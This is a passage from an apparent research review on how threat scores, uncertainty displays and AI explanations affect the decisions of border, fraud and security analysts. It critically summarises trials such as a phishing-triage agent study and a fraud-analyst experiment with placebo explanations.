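Another option is to factor confidence into the probability and display a single number. Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, proposes this for intelligence reports. The estimate starts at the base rate, and the analyst's confidence determines how far their own judgement may move it. For example, if the base rate is 1%, the analyst's own estimate is 40%, and the evidence justifies giving that estimate a weight of one third, the result is ⅔ × 1% + ⅓ × 40% = 14%. This prevents a weakly supported 40% from looking like a well-supported one, and it gives the officer a number to compare with a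 threshold. But a reader who sees only the 14% can't tell whether a lookup would be worthwhile, so the confidence rating is still useful beside it.

### One passenger, six displays

The table compares six ways of showing this passenger's threat score. As before, wrongly refusing entry counts as a loss of 20 units. The threshold for a check is about 2%, and the threshold for refusing entry rather than admitting the passenger without a check is about 29%.

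| Display | What the officer can decide | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk" | Look at this passenger before others | It could mean 14% or 80%, so the officer may refuse entry |
| 14% | Check, but don't refuse | It seems negligible to someone who acts only above 50% |
| 14 in 100 | The same, and expect 86 of 100 such checks to find nothing | The officer may not know which 100 passengers it refers to |
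| 5% to 30% | Check, because even 5% is above the threshold | The officer may pick whichever end fits a first impression |
| Harmless or threat | Don't rule out either | It looks like a fifty-fifty chance |
| Expected cost: admit 7, check 0.86, refuse 17.2 | Check, because it costs least | Somebody's opinion about the costs looks like a measurement |

"High risk" and "very unlikely to be a threat" can both be accurate labels for this passenger. If 1% of passengers at this border are threats, a 14% probability is 14 times the average but still "very unlikely" under the US standard. "High risk" compares the passenger with others, while "very unlikely" describes the probability itself. An officer who sees only one label could easily overreact or underreact.

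Giving the score as 14 in 100 rather than 14% makes it harder for users to forget the 86 harmless passengers. It also prompts users to ask who the 100 are. They might be passengers on the same route, everyone with the same score, or cases from another country's data. The percentage also depends on which group is used, but doesn't draw attention to it.

As long as the officer can check, the uncertainty within the range of 5% to 30% doesn't affect the decision. At 30%, the expected loss is 14 units for refusal, 15 for admission without a check and only 0.7 for a check. The uncertainty would matter at an unstaffed gate that could only open or stay shut, because the range includes the 29% threshold for refusal.

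A set of possible verdicts depends heavily on a cut-off that the officer never sees. With the cut-off of 0.7 from the conformal prediction example, the set includes only labels with a probability of at least 30%. The software would mark this passenger "harmless", although the probability of a threat is seven times the threshold for a check. With a separate cut-off of 0.9 for threats, the set would contain both labels.

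Expected harm is the easiest display to act on and to manipulate. If a missed threat were only 5 times as harmful as a needless check, the expected harm would be 0.7 for admitting the passenger and 0.86 for checking. The dashboard would then recommend no check, even though the evidence about the passenger had not changed.

A dashboard could combine the most useful parts in one line, such as "14% (14 in 100 similar passengers); check above 2%". This gives the officer the probability, a reminder that most such alarms are false, and the agency's threshold for a check. A separate confidence rating could show when to look for more evidence before deciding.

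### What happens when people see the uncertainty?

Telling people that a number is uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in the number and its source in five experiments reported in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). The experiments involved 5,780 people in total, included one on the BBC News website, and covered topics such as immigration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty, and trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words. Organisations sometimes hide uncertainty for fear of losing trust, and these results give them little reason to. However, the experiments used published statistics, so the results may not apply to people who have to decide whether to stop somebody at a border.

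Trusting a system to the right degree doesn't guarantee better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict whether someone had a high income, with help from a model much simpler than today's AI systems. Seeing the model's confidence helped people trust it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks so that they can correct its mistakes. A border officer told that a score is uncertain needs other information, such as the passenger's answers to questions.

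In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets of possible answers, which grow when the model is less certain, with sets of a fixed size. Both kinds contained the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the conformal sets. This is encouraging for an analyst choosing among twenty kinds of attack, because a set can reduce the options to three. It is less relevant to a choice between "threat" and "harmless", because any set with more than one answer would include both.

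A newer experiment, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), tested warnings about AI by randomly assigning 500 people to five groups before showing them conversations with a health chatbot. One group saw only a standard disclaimer, while the other four read a series of cards about the risks. The cards were either general or specific to health, and some also explained why language models make such mistakes. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the disclaimer, and the health-specific ones lowered it further.

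But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on the chatbot. Confidence was higher only among those who already knew more about AI, and lower among those less fond of analytical thinking. Zhou and colleagues used self-reports and did not measure whether people relied on the chatbot at the right times, and health questions differ from security alerts. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about putting "this score may be wrong" on every alert. Such a label gives analysts a reason to distrust all the scores equally but doesn't help them tell which ones are wrong.

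### Showing the cost of a decision

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to connect uncertainty with the decision. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose an alert triage display that shows a recalibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation to escalate or close the alert, based on their 9% escalation threshold.

They compared this "aligned" display with a basic one that shows only a verdict and a "misaligned" one that shows the model's raw confidence. The table gives the results for two detection models, with cost calculated as 10 × missed attacks + false alarms:

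| Model | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Basic | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Basic | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

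The differences come from a simulation in which nobody saw the displays. Each "analyst" was a fixed rule that escalated alerts above 50%, 70% or 9%. The simulation shows that a low threshold is better when missed attacks are expensive, which follows from the cost formula. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that analysts who see raw confidence will wait for 70%, and that those who see the new display will always follow its advice. A real analyst might ignore a recommendation to escalate an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless, especially after a long run of false alarms.

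Even under these assumptions, the evidence against the misaligned display is mixed. With the random forest, it led to 109 more missed attacks than the basic display but 4,353 fewer false alarms, so its total cost was slightly lower. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study in which 25 students and 15 security practitioners would each use all three displays, but they have left it for future work.

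Bench goes a step further and expresses uncertainty directly as money. His example is a wearable device that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. In his deliberately simple model, following up a false alarm costs about $690. A missed case costs the price of treating a stroke, $44,929, multiplied by the chance that the patient will have one within a year. Take a patient whose probability of having the condition is 30%:

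| Yearly stroke risk if missed | Expected cost of no follow-up | Expected cost of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.3 × $1,123 = $337 | 0.7 × $690 = $483 |
| 5.5% | 0.3 × $2,471 = $741 | 0.7 × $690 = $483 |

The device is equally uncertain about both patients, but follow-up is the cheaper choice only for the second. A confidence figure of 30% would not show this difference. (The table leaves out the fixed cost of screening, which is the same either way.)

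Bench then compared two methods for choosing which of the device's predictions to set aside. One discarded those closest to 50%, and the other discarded those with the highest expected cost. On ordinary recordings, the second method lowered the average cost by 3.5% to 13.2%, with the largest saving where a missed case had the highest cost. With moderate noise in the signal, the result ranged from a 0.5% increase to a 12.9% reduction. Part of the advantage came from a better threshold for follow-up, and the advantage shrank when both methods used a 50% threshold.

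These results come from recordings, and no doctor or patient took part. Bench writes that only tests with the intended users can show whether the display improves understanding, trust or decisions. He also warns that a cost figure can seem more objective than it is if the display leaves out the assumptions behind it. The passenger's "refuse: 17.2" has the same problem. It depends on the agency's judgment that a wrongful refusal is 20 times as bad as a needless check, and the passenger might put that number much higher.

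## Do explanations improve the decisions of security and fraud analysts?

There is little evidence so far that explanations improve analysts' decisions. In the most careful test with professional fraud analysts, explanations of a threat score made analysts more confident in their decisions and often slower to make them, but the decisions were no better. In a larger trial, security analysts who saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations raised fewer false alarms than a control group, but they missed more of the threats that the agent had wrongly cleared. Some smaller studies report improvements, but their designs can't show that the explanations caused them.

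### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the score. Suppose analysts judge 70% of alerts correctly on their own, 80% with a score, and 80% with a score and an explanation. Researchers who leave out the score-only group will credit the explanation with a 10-point improvement that it didn't cause. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise a study of five anaesthetists by Lundberg and colleagues for this reason. The anaesthetists were better at spotting the risk of low blood oxygen with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither, but nobody tested them with the predictions alone.

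Researchers can test whether an explanation's content matters by comparing it with a placebo, meaning a random or irrelevant explanation. If highlighting the last two digits of a network address helps analysts as much as highlighting the model's real reasons, the benefit must come from something other than the content, such as a prompt to look again.

The share of threats among the test cases should match the share in real work. Someone who approves every payment is right 50% of the time if half the payments are fraudulent, but 85% of the time if only 15% are. A display that only makes people approve more payments can therefore look harmful in one sample and helpful in another.

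The system also has to make some mistakes during the test, and the researchers have to know which verdicts are wrong. If it makes none, people who follow it blindly score perfectly, and the test can't detect overreliance. Researchers therefore often plant errors.

Evaluations should also weight mistakes by the harm they cause. An analyst who blocks ten genuine payments makes as many errors as one who lets through ten frauds, but the second analyst has probably cost the company more.

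Finally, the participants should be practitioners working on a task they face in their job. Many experiments instead ask members of the public to predict a model's output from its explanation. Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Amarasinghe and colleagues, found that neither people's success at such predictions nor their ratings of the explanations indicated how much the explanations helped them with a real task.

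### An AI agent for phishing emails

Employees report suspicious emails to their company's security operations center (SOC), and most of these emails turn out to be harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts them, giving each a verdict and a short explanation. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the agent with 167 professional analysts from outside the company.

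Each analyst judged 25 emails, and chance decided which of three groups the analyst joined:

- **Control (52 people):** the emails came in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Blind (59 people):** the emails that the agent considered malicious came first, but the analysts didn't know this.
- **Aware (56 people):** the order was the same, and the analysts saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email. They also learned that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

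Analysts who made a good-faith effort earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. Recognising a malicious email earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing some verdicts and replacing the explanations to match. For example, a malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email the agent appeared to have cleared and one harmless email it appeared to have flagged. The verdicts on the other 4 malicious and 19 harmless emails were correct.

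Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless, as the product does, and that analysts review only the rest. In the trial, analysts reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono afterwards calculated the figure for the shorter queue.

The figure of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and is right in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts, the gain is 5.0 times. Bono writes that this accuracy is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. With the same agent, the gain falls to 3.1 times if 20% of the reported emails are malicious, instead of the roughly 12% in the collection.

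Most of the gain came from giving analysts a shorter, prioritised queue. If 12 of 100 emails are malicious and a perfect agent removes the other 88, an analyst finds threats much faster even without help judging them. Bono used the Blind group to measure this effect and attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to it. The other 17% came from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

No group saw the verdicts without the explanations, so the explanations may have contributed most of that 17% or none of it. The explanations were in a separate text file, among the screenshots and other evidence for each email, and Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened it.

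### What happened when the agent was wrong

The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email. The control group saw the same kinds of email without the agent's verdicts.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' mistake | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Called it harmless | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |
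| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |

Each person saw one threat email that the agent had wrongly cleared. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the agent's output missed the threat (46%), compared with about 9 of 52 people in the control group (17%). A gap that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.001).

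For harmless emails that the agent had wrongly flagged, the difference was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts don't automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That may be true, but one email per person is weak evidence. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer false alarms to 24 points more.

Bono also notes that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, which suggests that the Aware group investigated those emails properly. But the Aware group saw most of them at the start of the queue, when the task was new, while the control group saw them in random order. The Aware group may therefore have spent some of the extra time learning how the test worked.

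The agent's output barely changed how many threats analysts caught across the whole queue. Of the five malicious emails in each queue, the Aware group caught about 4.1 on average (4 × 0.88 + 0.54), as did the control group (4 × 0.82 + 0.83). The clear improvement was in false alarms, which fell from about 7 to 3 among the 20 harmless emails. That saves a SOC real work, but an attacker who can fool the agent now has a better chance of fooling the analyst too.

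The planted errors may not be typical of the agent's real mistakes. Bono made sure that the replacement explanations didn't obviously contradict the emails. The agent's explanation for a real mistake might be one that an analyst could recognize as wrong, or it might fit the email better than a borrowed explanation does.

### Letting the agent close cases

To address the missed threats, Bono proposes letting the agent close the cases it considers harmless. He argues that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway, so their time is better spent on the emails the agent has flagged.

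Bono concludes that this does not reduce protection. With an agent that was 80% accurate, analysts caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, one of the trial's original questions was whether this share would stay within about 3 percentage points of the manual result. The estimated drop was 9 points, or 4 after he adjusted for the analysts' experience. A trial of this size can't show that such a drop is due only to chance.

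In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reported emails, 120 are malicious. An agent with 80% accuracy flags 120 emails, 96 of them correctly, and closes the other 880, including 24 threats. Analysts who can see its verdicts when they review those 880 emails will find about 13 of the threats, or one for every 68 emails, if they do as well as the Aware group. Without the verdicts, they will find about 20, or one for every 44, if they do as well as the control group.

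If a missed threat is 50 times as harmful as a needless check, finding 13 threats justifies 650 checks, but the review requires 880. On these numbers, Bono is right that showing analysts the cleared emails along with the verdicts is a poor use of their time. Reviewing without the verdicts looks worthwhile, because finding 20 threats justifies 1,000 checks. However, the control group also raised many more false alarms, and following those up could cancel the advantage.

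A SOC can give analysts a random sample of the cleared emails with the verdicts hidden, and use the results to decide whether a larger review is worthwhile.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the score and the explanations separately, working with a large online shop whose model gives every payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically approves the payments with low scores, about 82% of the total, and declines those with high scores, about 3%. Most of the rest go to analysts, who can approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

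Three professional fraud analysts reviewed 500 payments in each of seven conditions, and about 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in real work. In one condition they saw only the payment details, and in another they also saw the score. Three conditions added an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for decision trees), which listed the six features with the largest effect on the score. The last two conditions were placebos, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

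To compare the costs of different mistakes, the researchers calculated the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions. With their chosen values, the formula is

loss = (0.8 × value of genuine payments declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine payments)

Approving a genuine payment is worth four times the payment to the shop, counting the sale itself and future purchases worth three times as much. Declining it has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases, so it costs on average 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. Approving a fraud costs three times the payment, because the shop loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. At these costs, an analyst who must either approve or decline should decline when the probability of fraud is above 0.8 ÷ 3.8, or about 21%.

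| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Also TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Also random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
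| Also irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from a drop in escalations, from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, because the researchers counted each escalation as 600 extra seconds. The score also raised accuracy, but it did not measurably reduce lost revenue.

Adding explanations did not significantly improve losses, accuracy or escalations. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter by about 14. The 6-second slowdown with LIME could have been due to chance. Yet the analysts felt better informed, and the share of decisions they were sure about was more than 10 percentage points higher than with the score alone.

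The analysts performed about as well with the placebos as with the real explanations on every measure. But they noticed that something was wrong with the placebos. They rated their information as much poorer than when they had no explanation, although they still had the payment details and the score. Their confidence stayed at about the level it had reached with the score alone. The content of the real explanations therefore affected the analysts' confidence but not the quality of their decisions.

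The table also shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest losses of the seven conditions. An analyst who approved every payment would have been about 85% accurate, better than in any of the conditions, but would have lost about 13% of the revenue if frauds and genuine payments had the same average value.

This is the best test of explanations in a fraud or security job, but it included only three analysts. They were the only ones available who did this work, and the main results held after the researchers adjusted for differences between them. The analysts saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last, so practice may have made the placebos look better. They also got none of the feedback on their decisions that helps them learn in their normal work.

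Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with TreeSHAP, and a rough 95% range for the difference runs from 27 points lower with TreeSHAP to 5 points higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, and the explanations may have made analysts miss more fraud.

The payments were also mostly ones that the model was unsure about. Explaining an uninformative score helps little, so the result might be different for payments with very high or low scores. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, and for a screen that used the explanations to direct attention to the relevant details.

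### Why an earlier fraud study looked better for explanations

The same three analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021). They were 62% accurate when they saw only the payment details, 51% when they also saw the score, and between 57% and 60% when they saw an explanation as well. Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations recovered some of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score.

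Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusion to differences in experimental design. In the earlier experiment, half of the payments were fraudulent, analysts couldn't escalate a payment, and all mistakes counted equally in the measure of success. Each condition also had fewer payments (200 or 300 instead of 500), and there were no placebos.

The design explains only part of the difference. Applying the later experiment's error rates to a sample with 50% fraud gives an accuracy of about 65% without the score, 69% with it, and 64% to 65% with a real explanation, so explanations would still not have looked helpful. This calculation assumes that analysts would behave the same way with more fraud in the queue, which may not be true.

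A simpler reason is that the earlier improvement may have been due to chance. Jesus and colleagues report that the difference between showing the score alone and showing it with an explanation was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that difference as significant, which makes the two studies' results seem to differ more than they do. Neither study provides good evidence that explanations helped.

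A result from the earlier experiment may also explain why LIME was the least popular method. The same feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations, so it couldn't help analysts tell most payments apart.

### Tests in cybersecurity

The largest direct test of explanations in cybersecurity had a similar result. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) asked 139 people with security knowledge to decide which internet domains to block, with help from an AI system. Only some of them saw explanations. The explanations didn't improve performance or increase perceived workload, and people who saw them reported less trust in the system.

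Participants seem to have had their own criteria for a malicious domain, and seeing where the AI separated malicious from benign domains could make a case more ambiguous. This is consistent with the fraud analysts' rise in confidence, because feeling sure of one's own decision is different from trusting the system. The comparison is stronger than most because it was large and each person saw only one version. It is still limited, because people with security knowledge may not have daily experience of blocking domains.

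Explanations can improve decisions only if analysts read them. For *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) added a TreeSHAP chart to a file scanner at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research organisation. They recorded eleven analysts' live work for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The malware detector raised 2,834 alerts over the two periods, and analysts selected 17 for further investigation. They opened an older form of explanation in 2 of the 9 cases before the change and the new chart in 2 of the 8 cases after it.

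Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that analysts rarely used the chart and that it did not improve their accuracy. The evidence for low use is good because it comes from software logs rather than recollections. The evidence on accuracy is extremely weak. The logs show whether analysts agreed with the detector, not whether they were right, and an analyst opened an explanation in only four cases. The researchers also surveyed all eleven analysts, but only one replied.

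Part of the problem was that the chart was not on the main dashboard, so analysts had to open another program and expand a panel to find it. Some had missed the training session. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also think they misjudged what analysts needed. The analysts already had the suspicious file and other sources they trusted, so studying the explanation from one detector among many was an inefficient way to reach a decision. The people who maintained the detector were more interested in the explanation, and all three of those interviewed wanted the chart to include a confidence figure.

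*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes how two researchers worked inside a SOC and saw that analysts repeatedly had to gather evidence from several systems. The researchers built an AI companion that collects this evidence and drafts a report but leaves the decision to the analyst. They first used it for their own alerts, then offered it to experienced colleagues for four months. Because use was voluntary, a simple comparison of alerts handled with and without the companion could partly reflect who chose to use it and for which alerts.

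### Two studies with better results

*ContextBuddy* (2025) reports a large improvement from a tool that selects which facts about an alert to show. Thirteen people judged four alerts in each condition. With all the available information, they got 34 of 52 decisions right (65.4%) and took 187 seconds per alert. With ContextBuddy's selection, they got 45 of 52 right (86.5%) and took 142 seconds per alert.

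Participants were more accurate with a shorter display, but twelve of the thirteen had no experience in detecting intrusions. The result may not apply to SOC analysts, who already know which fields to ignore. Both conditions included SHAP explanations, so the improvement came from removing information, and it disappeared when participants could switch back to the full list. The study supports shorter displays for beginners, but it can't show whether explanations help.

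Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. Workload is the participants' own rating from 0 to 100:

| Style | Accuracy | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
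| Short written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactuals | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The counterfactuals included sliders that let participants test what would change the recommendation. Participants made significantly more correct decisions with this style or the combined one than with the confidence bar or the written reasons alone. The difference between the counterfactual and combined styles could have been due to chance. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but beginners sometimes accepted them uncritically.

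These results are useful for choosing between styles, but they don't show that any style is better than no explanation, because every participant always had an explanation. The study didn't include a placebo explanation either. Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were correct, so people may have done better with the combined style because it persuaded them to follow good advice more often. If so, the same style could lead to more mistakes with a less reliable AI.

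The "trust calibration" score was also highest for the combined style, but it comes from a questionnaire about trust. It shows that people trusted the system more, but not that they trusted it at the right times. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that the sample is small and calls the design advice preliminary.

Research from other fields suggests smaller effects. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set answers. People with explained AI advice did better than people with no AI. But in comparisons involving 7,706 participants, explained advice improved performance only slightly more than advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference,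 so the ranking of styles in Rajhans' experiment may not hold elsewhere.

### The missing experiment

Bono's trial had planted errors, and the fraud experiment had a group that saw the verdicts without explanations, but neither study had both. A SOC could combine the two designs using alerts it has already resolved. Every analyst would see the AI's verdicts, some of them deliberately wrong, and a random half of the alerts would also show the AI's explanations. A third condition with placebo explanations would show whether any effect came from the content of the explanations.

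Such a test needs many planted errors. Suppose analysts miss 46% of wrongly cleared threats when they see the verdict and its explanation, and the SOC wants to know whether hiding the explanation would reduce this to 31%. It would need about 160 judgements of wrongly cleared threats with explanations and 160 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In a team of 12, each analyst would have to judge about 27 of these threats. They would also need plenty of correctly judged alerts mixed in, because they would soon learn to ignore an AI that was obviously wrong all the time.

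## Why do explanations reassure people when the score is wrong, and what reduces this?

An explanation usually gives reasons to believe the verdict, and people accept a verdict more readily when it comes with such reasons, even if it is wrong. The Microsoft phishing trial couldn't separate the effect of the agent's explanations from the effect of its verdicts, but experiments outside security have, mostly with members of the public.

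In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested 1,626 people on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave a recommendation and its confidence, and some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

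The main novelty was matching the AI's accuracy to the participants'. Earlier studies had credited explanations with improving decisions, but their AIs were more accurate alone than people were with the AI's help. In one, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With such an AI, anything that makes people follow it more often will look helpful.

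The benefit of explanations disappeared when the AI was about as accurate as the people using it. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when an explanation was added. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by one of the researchers did not do significantly better, so poor quality is unlikely to be the only reason explanations didn't help.

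Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews on their own, and may have learned to rely on the AI less.

### Is the mere presence of an explanation enough?

People may treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without judging what it says. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An LLM answered every question and was wrong half the time, though participants didn't know how often. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both or neither:

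| What came with the answer | Agreed when the LLM was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with unexplained answers was higher when they were wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65% of participants wanted to ask one, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. In their comments, 28 participants said they had rejected answers for lacking an explanation, which suggests that simply having one had some influence on whether people accepted an answer.

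But people did react to what the explanations said. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. The fraud trial also suggests that content matters, since real explanations made analysts surer of their decisions but placebo explanations did not.

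### Fluent text taken for evidence

People notice a contradiction more easily than they notice that a plausible argument supports a false claim. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was correct and, in a separate request, why a wrong answer was correct. When there were no sources, participants rated the justifications for wrong answers at 5.51 out of 7 and those for right answers at 5.52.

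*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists features of LLM text that could cause this, including a confident tone, expert-like structure and citations. The paper argues that readers confuse polish with reliability, because an LLM can state a fabrication as fluently as a fact. This is a particular problem for threat scores, because a bar chart for a wrong score may look odd to an experienced analyst, but an LLM can often turn the same score into a reasonable-sounding paragraph.

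Links to sources can reassure people in the same way. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the LLM was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Since people chose whether to click, the clickers may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about a minute longer on each question.

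### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos (2022) argues in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide strategically whether to engage with an explanation. Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance in some of these conditions.

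In a simple version of this argument, a person checks the AI's answer if

chance that it is wrong × harm if it is wrong > effort of checking

Suppose 5% of an agent's verdicts are wrong and each mistake gives an analyst an extra hour of work later. Checking a verdict then saves three minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if the check takes two minutes but not if it takes five. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it cuts the check from five minutes to two, for instance by displaying a file's hash, but not if it is a long paragraph that adds a minute of reading. The analyst may also give the harm too little weight, because most of the harm from a missed attack falls on the company.

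Time pressure makes checking harder, but there is little evidence that it makes explanations more reassuring. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI suggestions made decisions under time pressure faster but less accurate. That research concerns suggestions in general, not explanations.

### Anchoring on the first verdict

Someone who sees the AI's verdict first may interpret everything else to fit it, which is called anchoring. One way to counter this is to make people think before they see the verdict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

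Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| Condition | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
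| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 49% without its help to 8% with it, and cognitive forcing recovered about half of that loss. But forcing made people more sceptical of good suggestions as well as bad ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. One suggestion in four was wrong, and these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

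The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly and two of them also slow people down or require an extra step. It also doesn't show how much harm the explanations did, because everyone who saw the suggestion also saw an explanation.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The effects of explanations cancelled out in one experiment, while explanations misled people in another and helped in a third. Analyses that combine many experiments also appear to conflict. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to performance. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering generative AI, drew on 420 papers and found that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations.

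Much of the conflict comes from how often the AI is right. Suppose an explanation makes people accept more of the AI's right answers, by a percentage points, and more of its wrong answers, by b points. If the AI is right in a share p of cases and there are only two possible answers, accuracy changes by

p × a − (1 − p) × b

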